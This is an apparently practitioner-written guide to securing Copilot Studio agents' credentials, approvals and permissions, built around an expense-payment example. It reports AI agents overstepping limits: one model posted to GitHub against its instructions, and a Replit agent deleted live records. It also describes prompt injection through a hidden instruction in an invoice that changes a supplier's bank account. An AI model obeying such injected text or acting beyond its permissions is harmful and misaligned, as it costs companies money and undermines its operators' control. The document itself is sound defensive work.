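When makers add a tool to a Copilot Studio agent, they choose whose sign-in details the tool uses. With maker-provided credentials, the tool runs on the maker's account, no matter who is talking to the agent. With end-user credentials, it runs on the account of the person in the chat.

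| | Maker-provided credentials | End-user credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply | The maker's, for every user | Each user's own |
| Does the user have to sign in to the service? | No | Yes, unless already signed in |
| Can the tool run with no user present? | Yes | No |

Microsoft warns that maker credentials can let users retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. This makes the agent a confused deputy, and makers sometimes intend it. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, through an agent that used his own read-only access. Read-only access limits the harm, but if Duffy later gets access to confidential records, the agent may start showing them to everyone who can open the chat.

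End-user credentials prevent this, but they don't stop an agent from misusing the authority its user does have. Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. If the agent follows the instruction, the finance system accepts the change because the manager is allowed to make it. Microsoft (2026) notes that such an attack can stay within the agent's permissions, which makes it hard to detect.

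The payment for the hotel bill shouldn't use end-user credentials, because the employee has no right to make company payments and shouldn't get one. It has to run on an account with more authority than he has. The maker's own login probably allows far more than the payment needs, so the flow should use a dedicated account that can pay only the bank accounts registered for employees, up to a limit.

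### Connections inside a flow

According to Microsoft's guide to combining flows with agents, the credential setting on an agent's tool affects only how the agent calls the flow. Each action inside the flow uses its own connection reference, a pointer to a stored sign-in for one service, and the maker has to change these references separately.

A maker who selects end-user credentials for "Reimburse expense" might therefore believe that the payment depends on the employee's permissions. But if the payment action uses the maker's own finance login, the flow still pays with the maker's permissions. This does little harm as long as the manager's approval comes before the payment action.

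Running a flow on the maker's login is riskier when nobody thought the flow needed an approval. For example, a flow might use the maker's login to return travel costs for whichever cost centre the agent names. An employee could then ask for the board's travel costs and get them. Makers should check the connection each action uses, including actions that only read data.

### Blocking maker credentials

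By default, makers can use both maker credentials and end-user credentials. An administrator can take that choice away with the setting "Control maker credential options". If the administrator blocks maker credentials, every tool of every agent in the environment immediately requires end-user credentials, including in agents that employees already use. The block also covers other stored credentials, such as API keys (secret codes that programs use to sign in). If the environment belongs to a group, the administrator can't exempt it from the group's setting.

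Microsoft has repeatedly moved the full release of this block. An early notice that itelio reposted gave early August 2025 for the preview and that autumn for general availability. cloudscout.one's *MC1142601* (2025), an archived notice of 27 August, gave 19 September for the full release, and cloudscout.one's *MC1168268* (2025) gave 30 October. According to Microsoft's release plan, the preview began on 3 September 2025 and general availability moved to August 2026. A later notice in itelio's collection specified 25 August. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM566997* (2026), published in July, also gave August but listed the feature as still in development. It is unclear whether Microsoft met that date, but administrators can check whether the setting still carries a preview label.

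It is also unclear whether the block applies to agent flows. Microsoft says it covers Power Automate flows that an agent uses as tools, and that each user must sign in for any connection such a flow uses, but doesn't mention agent flows by name. If the block applies to "Reimburse expense", the flow will need the employee's own login to the finance system, and the payment will fail because he isn't allowed to pay anyone. If it doesn't, the administrator may believe she has blocked stored credentials while the flow continues to use one. A company can find out by having somebody with no rights in the finance system run a test copy of the flow.

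Administrators can easily confuse this setting with "Authentication for agents", which determines how people sign in to the agent itself (Microsoft, *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*). An agent can require every employee to sign in and still carry out all their requests on the maker's account.

Microsoft has also planned a narrower safeguard. According to a notice reposted by itelio, a preview from 24 July 2026 prevents makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on unsafe identities, including maker credentials not meant for reuse. This could prevent a common problem, in which a maker builds an agent for herself with her own login and later shares it with her whole department.

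### Agents that run with nobody signed in

An agent that processes supplier invoices at night has no user to sign in. Microsoft warns that agents started by a schedule or an event fail once an administrator blocks maker credentials. A company that wants to block these credentials for its chat agents should therefore keep background agents in a separate environment, where maker credentials remain available but only a few people can build agents.

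reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, recommends treating maker credentials in such agents like a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The account should have few permissions, and somebody should monitor its use. In the guide's example, an agent answers holiday enquiries by email. The maker leaves only "Send email" and "Reply to email" switched on, so a hidden instruction in an enquiry can't make the agent search the mailbox.

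The agent could still send a message to any address. If it only answers enquiries, the maker could switch off "Send email" too. Least privilege often depends on small decisions like this one, and a maker in a hurry is likely to leave everything on.

Microsoft has planned an alternative in which each user supplies credentials for the event that starts the agent. cloudscout.one's *MC1066888* gave 2 June 2025 as its release date. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* listed it again among the features for 2026, but as of June it was not in Microsoft's list for April to September. Makers shouldn't base a design on it until they can see it in the product.

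### An identity for each agent

If ten agents use the same maker's login, the finance system can't identify which of them made a payment. An Entra agent identity lets administrators tell them apart, at least within Microsoft's own services. Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* describes the original version, which administrators could turn on for each environment. New agents now get an identity automatically. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* points out that Microsoft gives both May and July 2026 as the start date, and Microsoft's migration guide uses a cut-off of 18 March. The best way to check an agent built that spring is to look for an "Entra Agent ID" in its advanced settings.

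When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio adds a permission to its identity for each connector the agent uses. According to Microsoft, administrators can then see in Entra which connectors an agent can call, and can set conditions on that access, such as requiring a particular network location. An administrator who looked at the expense agent after the change would see that it had the payment connector, but not how much it could pay or to whom.

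An agent's tools may also use a different identity from the agent's own. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says that agents use their identities to authenticate with services and with channels such as Teams. A payment connector may still sign in as the maker, in which case the finance system would record the maker's name.

Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* tells administrators to distinguish between agents that use their own identity, agents that act on behalf of a user, and agents that have their own user account. Microsoft has offered user accounts for agents in preview since October 2026, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams. The distinction matters for Conditional Access, Entra's rules for when an account may sign in. KBY Technologies warns that a rule for users doesn't cover agents' user accounts, so a company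 that blocks its employees from signing in from abroad would need a separate rule for those accounts. Conditional Access for agents also requires extra licences and doesn't apply to access with an API key.

Some of Microsoft's recent defaults work against least privilege. Copilot Studio now adds Work IQ, a service that gives agents access to emails, files and meetings, to every new agent. KBY Technologies reports that Work IQ's write operations are on by default, subject to the organisation's permissions and policies. An agent that only answers questions about the travel policy doesn't need write operations. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that from November 2026 ordinary users can create blueprints, the templates for agent identities, unless an administrator turns this off.

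### Policies on connectors and outside tools

Data policies determine which connectors makers can use in an environment. The older kind sorts connectors into groups and stops makers from combining connectors from different groups, such as the company's finance system and a social media service. Advanced connector policies, which Microsoft (2025) introduced as a preview in May 2025, allow only approved connectors and actions and block everything else by default, so nobody has to predict which new connector might be dangerous.

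Copilot Studio also reaches MCP servers through connectors, so administrators can use these policies to decide which outside tool servers makers may add. An administrator should find out who runs a server before approving it, because its owner can change what the tools do. Even an approved server may return unsafe output, such as a document with hidden instructions.

In the expense example, a connector policy would have stopped the maker from giving the agent direct access to payments. But the "Reimburse expense" flow needs the payment connector too. If the agent and the flow are in the same environment, a policy that blocks the connector for the agent also blocks it for the flow.

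A company could get around this by using two environments with different policies. The agent runs in the first, where it writes each claim to a list but has no access to the payment connector. A flow in the second picks up new claims from the list, asks the manager to approve them and pays those that are approved. This design takes more work, and the agent can't simply wait for the flow's reply. But a maker in the first environment can't accidentally add another way to pay claims, because the policy there blocks the payment connector.

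Connector policies don't check whether a payment is reasonable. In the second environment, the flow may use the payment connector for €64 or €64,000, so the finance system still needs its own limit.

### Microsoft Defender's check before each tool call

When Microsoft Defender or other security software checks an agent's tool calls, the agent normally proceeds if the software returns an error or doesn't answer within one second. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, administrators can block the call in these cases by changing "Set error behavior" to "Block the query".

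A note at the end of the same instructions says that the agent proceeds if it has no decision within one second, but doesn't mention the "Block the query" option. The note probably describes the default. Copilot Studio also accepts checking software that customers write themselves, so a company could test whether "Block the query" works by using a service that deliberately waits two seconds.

Blocking is the right setting for an environment with payment tools, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. However, an outage of the security software would then stop all affected tool calls in the environment, including harmless ones. This is another reason to keep payment agents in a separate environment from agents that answer questions about the travel policy.

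The check runs when the orchestrator is about to use a tool, so Defender would receive the call to "Reimburse expense" but presumably not the payment action inside the flow. Microsoft also says the check skips "classic agents", which here seems to mean agents that don't let a model choose their tools, rather than all agents built in the older version of Copilot Studio.

The data that Copilot Studio sends to the security software includes the agent's reasons for choosing the tool. Anthropic withholds such reasons from its own automatic check. A company that writes its own checking service could ignore these reasons and apply fixed rules, such as refusing any direct payment above €500 by any agent the check covers.

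When Defender blocks a call, the user receives a message and security staff get an alert. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender still blocks calls if the company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to it, but the alerts don't appear. Security staff may then not learn of repeated attempts to misuse the agent, whether by an employee or through a document he opened.

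A company may also have lost this protection without noticing. Microsoft announced that Defender's security features for Copilot Studio agents, including real-time protection, would require an Agent 365 licence from 1 July 2026. But it also said in the announcement that real-time protection for Copilot Studio through Defender for Cloud Apps, an older product, remains unchanged. Administrators should confirm that the check still works, for instance by seeing whether it blocks a test agent given an obviously suspicious instruction.

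In October 2026, Microsoft announced permissions that change with an agent's task and behaviour. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) gives the example of an expense agent that encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated. The system could then remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. Company-wide policies would also prevent an agent from obtaining authority its user lacks. This would directly address the confused deputy problem, but reimbursements would still need a separate account because employees can't make payments themselves.

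### A test of rules enforced outside the model

Microsoft's announcement of the runtime check gives no figures on how many attacks it stops. Researchers have published results for other systems that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program with the necessary tool calls. The other reads emails and documents but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies fixed rules before each call. For example, the software could refuse to send a file to an address that came from a document instead of the user.

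On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. For payments, completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred seems reasonable, because a person can handle the ones that fail.

The result doesn't transfer directly to Copilot Studio, because Copilot Studio works differently. Somebody also has to write the rules for every tool, and rules of this kind can't detect false data. If someone alters a receipt from €460 to €640, the amount still comes from the expected document and the payment goes to the right employee. Somebody who knows about the trip or can ask the hotel has to catch the change.

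### Who can edit the flow

A person who can edit a flow can remove its approval step. They can probably also use its credentials, by changing the payee and letting the flow pay through its stored connection. Edit rights over a payment flow are therefore almost as sensitive as the right to make payments.

Companies can give these rights away by accident. According to Microsoft, a maker who shares an agent with editor permissions also shares the flows it uses, so a colleague who only wants to improve the agent's greeting would also get access to "Reimburse expense". Sharing only a flow is easier to control, because a maker can add someone as a co-owner in Power Automate, with full edit access to the flow, without giving them access to the agent.

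An approval needs the opposite arrangement, where people can edit the agent but not the flow. The two-environment design provides this as long as the agent's makers have no editing role in the second environment. People who do have that role should not be able to approve their own changes.

Companies often avoid editing the live environment directly by building in a test environment and copying finished work across through a controlled process. Multistage approvals complicate this because someone with edit rights in the live environment has to rebuild them there by hand. An administrator can grant those rights temporarily and remove them once a second person has tested the flow.

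### Gateways that hold the credential

A credential-holding gateway is a service between the agent and another system. It holds the sign-in details for that system and does not share them with the agent. With a gateway in front of the finance system, a payment would go as follows.

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay €640 to an employee.
2. The gateway checks its rules and sends a request to someone in finance.
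3. If she approves, the gateway signs in to the finance system and makes that one payment.
4. The gateway returns the result to the agent.

Vendors of such products typically advertise that the agent never sees the password. An agent can't leak a password it doesn't have, but the approval gives little protection if the agent can use the login freely afterwards. Some designs give the agent a temporary credential instead of making the payment themselves. Unless that credential is valid only for the approved amount and payee, the agent could use it for other payments until it expires.

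If the approver doesn't answer or the gateway fails, the agent can't sign in, so it can't make the payment. With Defender's check, the agent already has what it needs to make the payment, so an administrator has to choose "Block the query" to get a similar result.

This protection depends on the gateway having the only copy of the credential. If a maker previously stored the same finance login in a connection, an agent or flow can still use it to pay without going through the gateway. When a company installs a gateway, it should therefore change the password and see which flows stop working, because those flows could have bypassed the gateway.

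## Approval in the workflow compared with limits on permissions

A forgotten copy of the finance login is one way around an approval, but a second tool on the same agent is probably more common, because a maker can add one in a few minutes for a good reason.

### Two routes to the same payment records

Suppose the finance system keeps a table of payments and each night pays every entry marked "ready". The expense agent can change this table in two ways. It can call the "Reimburse expense" flow, which requests a manager's approval and then adds an entry. It can also use the "Update payment record" tool, which a maker added so that the agent could reissue bounced payments. This tool writes to the table directly, without approval.

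Makers can give an agent both an approval flow and a separate tool in the course of ordinary work. In its training exercise on expense claims, Microsoft has makers build an approval flow and then give the same agent an email tool for telling the employee the outcome. If the agent misuses the email tool, it may tell an employee about an approval that nobody gave, and misusing a tool that writes to payment records could cost the company money.

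A simple formula helps to compare the possible repairs:

**share of harmful actions stopped = c × d**

Here c is coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 harmful payments a year, 70 go through the flow and 30 through the direct tool, so c = 0.7. Managers catch 80% of those they see, so d = 0.8. The approval step therefore stops 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56% of the harmful payments. Managers approve 14 of the remaining 44 by mistake, and nobody reviews the other 30.

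Better reviewing can't make up for the missing coverage. If training raised d to 0.95, the approval would stop about 67 payments, and managers who never made a mistake would stop 70. Closing the direct route and leaving the managers as they are would stop 80 (1 × 0.8 = 0.8).

Closing the route also sends the managers more requests, and they may check each one less carefully. In this example, the change is still worthwhile if they catch more than 56% of the harmful payments.

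The formula counts payments, so it may not reflect how much money is lost. Suppose the 70 harmful payments in the flow average €600, because the form is for travel costs, and the 30 made through the direct tool average €5,000. The harmful payments total €192,000, and the managers stop €33,600 of that. The approval step therefore stops 56% of the harmful payments but only 17.5% of their value.

Coverage can also fall over time. A dishonest employee who learns that the agent can "reissue" payments will stop filing false claims through the form. The 0.7 applies to mistakes and frauds by people who don't know about the other route, so a company shouldn't rely on last year's figure.

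A company can't know c exactly, because it doesn't know all its harmful payments. But it can compare the finance system's list of payments with the list of approvals. Any payment without a matching approval took another route. This comparison measures coverage of all payments rather than harmful ones, but it quickly reveals routes that nobody had thought of.

### Repairing the direct route

The easiest repair is to tell the agent to use "Update payment record" only for bounced payments, but an instruction alone doesn't prevent other uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published results on GitHub even though its instructions told it to post them only to Slack. The other repairs don't depend on the model following an instruction.

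If the company **gives the direct tool its own prompt**, the agent has to ask a person before using it. Every harmful payment then reaches a reviewer, so c rises to 1, but the reviewers no longer all catch the same share. If the prompt appears in the chat, the employee who asked for the money answers it, even if he invented the claim. If employees catch 40% of the 30 harmful payments that go through the tool, the company stops 56 + 12 = 68. Sending the prompt to someone in finance who catches 80% would raise the total to 80.

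If the direct tool is removed and the same harmful requests go through the flow instead, the managers stop 80 of them. Removing the tool also means the agent can no longer reissue payments, so someone in finance has to do that by hand. The fix lasts until another maker gives this agent or a different one a similar tool.

**Allowing only the flow's identity to write.** The finance system accepts new entries from the flow's account and refuses them from every other account that agents and flows use. The managers again stop 80. The difference is that if somebody adds another tool, it fails the first time the agent tries it.

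| | Harmful payments stopped | Approved by mistake | Never reviewed | If a maker adds another direct tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 56 | 14 | 30 | It can pay without approval |
| Prompt on the direct tool, answered by the employee | 68 | 32 | 0 | It can pay without approval |
| Direct tool removed | 80 | 20 | 0 | It can pay without approval |
| Only the flow's identity may write | 80 | 20 | 0 | The finance system refuses it |

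A prompt is still useful if the company can't change the finance system, which is common with software it rents.

### How to give the permission only to the flow

This design keeps the approval in the workflow and uses a permission to stop agents from paying without approval. The company could set it up as follows.

1. An administrator creates an account for "Reimburse expense" and lets it add entries to the payment table.
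2. The administrator removes that right from all the other accounts that agents, flows and makers use.
3. The maker changes the flow's payment action to the new account and doesn't share the connection with any other flow or tool.
4. A tester asks the agent to pay through "Update payment record" and checks that the finance system refuses.
5. The tester files a claim through the flow, has a manager reject it, and checks that no entry appears in the table.

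Makers often forget the test in step 4 because the flow works without it. If a company creates the new account but leaves the old rights in place, the old way to pay still works alongside the new one.

For any action that changes something, PromptQL recommends a design like the two-environment one described earlier. The agent only adds a proposal to a queue, and a separate process carries it out after approval.

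Reissuing bounced payments needs its own flow. It could accept only the original payment's number, check that the bank returned that payment, and pay the same amount to the same employee. A manager has already approved the expense, so she needn't approve it again. But payments often bounce because the bank details were wrong, and a fraudster would also supply a new account number. The flow should take the account number from the staff register or ask somebody in finance to confirm it.

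Two weaknesses remain. Anyone who can edit the flow can remove the approval, so edit rights still need the protection described earlier. And if the flow breaks, the company can't pay any expenses through it. Finance staff will want a manual way to pay in an emergency, and it should require two people so that no one can use it to avoid review.

### Split claims

In Microsoft's example, a condition sends claims above $5,000 to a manager. If an employee files three claims of $4,900 and the AI screening approves each one, the employee receives $14,700 without the manager seeing any of them. This can happen even when all three claims go through the flow rather than the direct tool, because the flow checks each claim separately.

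US government buyers have long had this problem. The US Army's *5113.270-90 Use of the Government commercial purchase card* forbids cardholders to split a purchase merely to avoid the requirements for larger ones. But a ban alone doesn't stop people from doing it. Auditors found that split transactions were still a problem at the General Services Administration, according to *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program*, a note by the law firm Jackson Kelly.

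The remedy is to apply the threshold to a total. GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* quotes a definition of this kind, in which the "aggregate amount" decides whether something counts as a small purchase. For expenses, the flow could add up everything the employee has claimed in the past 30 days, including the new claim. The three claims would then go like this:

- The first brings the total to $4,900, and the flow pays it after the screening.
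- The second brings it to $9,800, so the manager gets a request.
- The third brings it to $14,700, so she gets another.

The employee may already have been paid for the first claim by the time the manager sees the second. The approval request should therefore list the employee's earlier claims, so that the manager can ask for the money back if the claims belong together.

The total also has to include pending claims. If the employee files all three within a minute and the flow adds up only paid claims, each run will calculate a total of zero and pay. The flow could record every claim before it calculates the total, but runs that start at the same moment may still omit each other's claims. The finance system is a better place to calculate the total because it can process payments one at a time and includes those from other flows.

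A monthly total also affects honest employees. A salesperson who travels every week might reach $5,000 by the tenth of the month, after which her manager has to approve every taxi. A total for each trip or each supplier would cause less trouble, but an employee could enter the same trip under two names. For most companies, a monthly total with a higher threshold for frequent travellers is probably the better compromise. It won't catch two colleagues who split one large bill, so an auditor should still look for several claims from the same hotel on the same date.

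### Records that change after the approval

Suppose an expense claim is an entry in a SharePoint list, and the flow asks a manager to approve €460 for a hotel. She approves the €460 two days later, but by then the employee has changed the entry to €640 to include parking and the minibar. If the flow reads the entry again before paying, it pays €640, and the history shows an approved claim.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* describes itself as the first study of the problem in agents built on language models. It gives the example of an attacker who swaps a configuration file after the agent has checked it. An approval leaves a much longer gap than most software checks because people take hours or days to answer.

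One remedy is to tie the approval to exact values. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, shows how a program can do this with a digest, a short code calculated from the contents of the request. If anybody changes the amount or the payee, the digest changes. The program stores the digest with the approver's name, an expiry time and a single-use number. Before acting, it recalculates the digest and stops if the two don't match. The single-use number prevents a retry from paying the same claim twice.

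Banks in Europe already follow a similar rule for many payments that customers confirm themselves. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the payment regulations, requires the confirmation code to be specific to the amount and payee that the customer agreed to, so a code for a €460 payment can't confirm a payment of €640. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method.

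A maker can get much of this protection without calculating a digest. The flow can save the values it sent to the manager and pay from those instead of reading the list again. Later edits to the list have no effect on the payment, and the employee has to file the parking fee separately.

Saved values don't help when something outside the claim changes, such as when finance has already paid it by hand, so the flow still has to check the claim's status before it pays. In a developer discussion, *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, one participant advises making this check part of the action, because a separate step before it still leaves a gap in which the status can change. For an expense, the finance system would accept an instruction such as "pay claim 318 only if it is still unpaid". If the connector has no such option, the maker can put the check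 directly before the payment, which shortens the gap from days to seconds.

Another contributor warns against requiring that nothing has changed since approval. An employee's new phone number shouldn't cancel her approved expense claim, because managers who have to approve the same claims again will pay less attention. Changes to the amount, payee, bank account, receipt or payment status matter, but the company can ignore most others.

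The slides use an expiry time of 15 minutes, which suits a program that acts as soon as someone approves. That would be too short for a company that pays all its expenses on Fridays. Rechecking on Friday would help such a company more than a short deadline.

### Values the approver never saw

An approved payment can also go wrong when nothing has changed. Suppose the manager's request shows the employee's name, €640 and "client meeting in Lyon", but not the bank account number. After she approves, an AI step reads that number from the uploaded document and passes it to the payment action. If the model misreads a digit, or the document contains a false number, the money goes to the wrong account, even though the manager approved a payment to the employee.

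The remedy is to check where each field of the payment action gets its value. Each value should come either from the request the manager approved or from a register that neither the employee nor the model can change. The bank account should come from a staff register, and the amount must match the request, even if a later step extracts a different total from the receipt. If a later step needs to change an approved value, the flow should send the manager a new approval request.

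An approved change can still have effects that are not in any field. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved change that marks an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, also creates a notification that nobody approved. The call succeeds, and the agent gets no sign that anything else happened.

Their system, EffectMatch, checks the result instead of the call. The application states in advance exactly which changes it approves. EffectMatch then runs the operation in a database transaction that it can still cancel, collects all the changes in the monitored part of the database, and saves them only if they match the approved list.

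In one test on three database tasks, the researchers made the database add a row, lose a row or alter a value without changing the agent's command. A system that checked commands against rules let all 27 faulty results through, although it had blocked all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the commands. EffectMatch blocked all 27 and completed the nine correct runs.

The researchers also tested EffectMatch on 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, running each three times. When they left out a step that changed data, ordinary execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, and EffectMatch saved none. But they used a saved correct run as the approved result, so EffectMatch already had the right answer, which a company doesn't have for a new expense claim. A smaller test on 12 tasks is more relevant because the researchers worked out the approved results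 beforehand from the request and the business rules. EffectMatch blocked all 117 wrong results and kept all 36 correct ones, though here too the researchers had planted the faults themselves.

EffectMatch can't cancel a change in an outside service that acts immediately, so it checks the result afterwards and stops later steps if something is wrong. If the service's reply gets lost, EffectMatch doesn't automatically resend the request, since the first one, such as a payment, may have gone through.

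A company can build a basic version of this check without new software. The finance system in the worked case pays overnight, so an evening flow could compare each new entry with the approved claim and hold any that differ. The flow should take the approved values from the approval record instead of relying on the agent's report of its actions.

### What permissions can't do

Limits on permissions don't prevent an undeserved payment that falls within them. Suppose the flow's account may pay registered employees up to €500, and an employee invents a hotel stay for €400. The permissions would allow the payment because the payee and the amount are both within the rules. The equivalent in the UT Austin slides is an operating system that can't distinguish a right grade from a wrong one.

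An agent with broad permissions can do a lot of damage. According to the slides, in July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software, deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. One credential gave the agent access to both the test system and the live one. The user recovered the data, but an agent restricted to the test system couldn't have deleted it.

NHI Mgmt Group, which trains people to manage the accounts that programs use, quotes a 2026 survey on AI systems in company infrastructure. Systems with only the permissions they needed had an incident rate of 17%, compared with 76% for systems with too many. This is weak evidence that permissions caused the difference, because companies that limit permissions are probably careful about other things too.

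Narrow permissions have the opposite problem, since they also block useful work. Suppose a company pays 1,000 expenses a month. Forty are above €500, and two of those 40 are false. If the finance system refuses everything above €500, it stops the two false payments and 38 legitimate ones. Employees who paid for a week's hotel themselves will complain, and the administrator may raise the limit to €5,000 to stop the complaints.

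A similar problem appeared in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. One of the comparison systems discarded a task's result whenever any tool reported an error. It discarded 21 of 618 correct results because the agent in those tasks had met an error and then recovered. It also let through all 138 wrong results caused by repeating a step, since the repeated step produced no error.

Referring unusual cases to a person usually works better than refusing them. Microsoft describes a policy engine, software that applies rules to an agent's actions, which can block a dangerous action or send it for approval. The sample code requests two approvals within 30 minutes. In the expense example, the finance system would hold each of the 40 large payments for somebody to release, with a link to the receipt and the manager's decision.

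The company can also make the permission as narrow as the approval. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes a payment protocol in which a user approves a mandate that sets out what an agent may do, and the party that makes the final check on the payment can see what the user approved. A mandate for €640 to a particular hotel would be both an approval and a limit. This works well when the user knows the details beforehand. If she approves "travel costs up to €3,000", the agent has a broad permission again.

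### The case for each approach

The best argument for an approval in the workflow is that many harmful payments look exactly like legitimate ones. If an employee invents a trip and claims an ordinary amount for it, any limit strict enough to block his claim would also block his colleagues' real ones. A manager who knows he was in the office that week can reject the claim.

The best argument for limiting permissions is that the limit also covers mistakes nobody foresaw. It applies to tools that a maker adds next year and to agents that run overnight, and it still applies after 50 requests, when a human approver may be tired. It also sets a maximum loss, which an approval alone can't do. If the flow's account can pay at most €1,000 a day, the company can lose no more than €30,000 through that account in a 30-day month, even if every approval is wrong.

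Product makers evidently see a need for both approval steps and limits on permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed research and products and counted 15 production systems and four plugins that ask for approval while an agent runs. It found that such approvals and settings that limit an agent's reach were the most widespread protections in industry. This finding shows what companies are willing to build, but it doesn't measure how well the protections work.

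If the finance system refuses a share p of the harmful payments outright, the earlier formula for the share the company stops becomes p + (1 − p) × c × d. Suppose the system refuses 30% of them because the payee isn't registered. With both routes open, the company stops 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.56, or about 69%. If only the flow can write to the table, it stops 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a manager might well have caught a payment to an unknown account anyway.

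For payments, a company should restrict the agent's permissions first and then decide which requests need a manager's approval. If it starts with approvals, managers may spend months on reviews that cover only 70% of the problem. Some actions, such as changing an employee's bank details, should not be available to the agent at all because a good process for them already exists elsewhere.

The approaches also leave different records. The approval history contains the manager's name, her decision and the time, which Microsoft always shows in UTC. If a manager in Paris approves a claim at half past midnight on 1 July, the history dates her decision 30 June, so an auditor might place it in the wrong quarter. The finance system records the payment but not the reason for it. When only the flow can write to the finance system, every payment has the same account name. The flow should add the claim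 number to each payment so that an auditor can find the employee and the approver.

When people have to file records themselves, even required ones may be missing. In the audit that Jackson Kelly describes, 23 of 35 randomly chosen card transactions lacked the required documents, and the auditors could resolve only six. A flow can avoid this by sending a claim to the manager only after the employee has attached a receipt.

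| | Approval step in the workflow | Limit on the permission | Approval step, and only that flow may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Only runs that pass through the workflow (70 of the 100 harmful payments in the example) | Every call from the accounts the limit applies to | Every payment by an agent or flow; staff who can pay by hand need a separate rule |
| **Judgement of the single case** | Good, if the reviewer has enough time and information | None beyond fixed rules, such as amount and payee | As good as the reviewer in the workflow |
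| **Delay** | Minutes to days for each reviewed request | Almost none for allowed payments; blocked ones wait for a person | The same as for the approval; if the flow breaks, payments stop |
| **Cost** | The reviewer's time for every request | Setting up and maintaining the rules, and dealing with legitimate payments they block | Reviewing time and setup, plus separate flows for tasks such as reissuing payments |
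| **Audit record** | Who decided, when, and what the request showed | Account, amount, payee and time, but no reason | Both records, if the flow adds the claim number to the payment |
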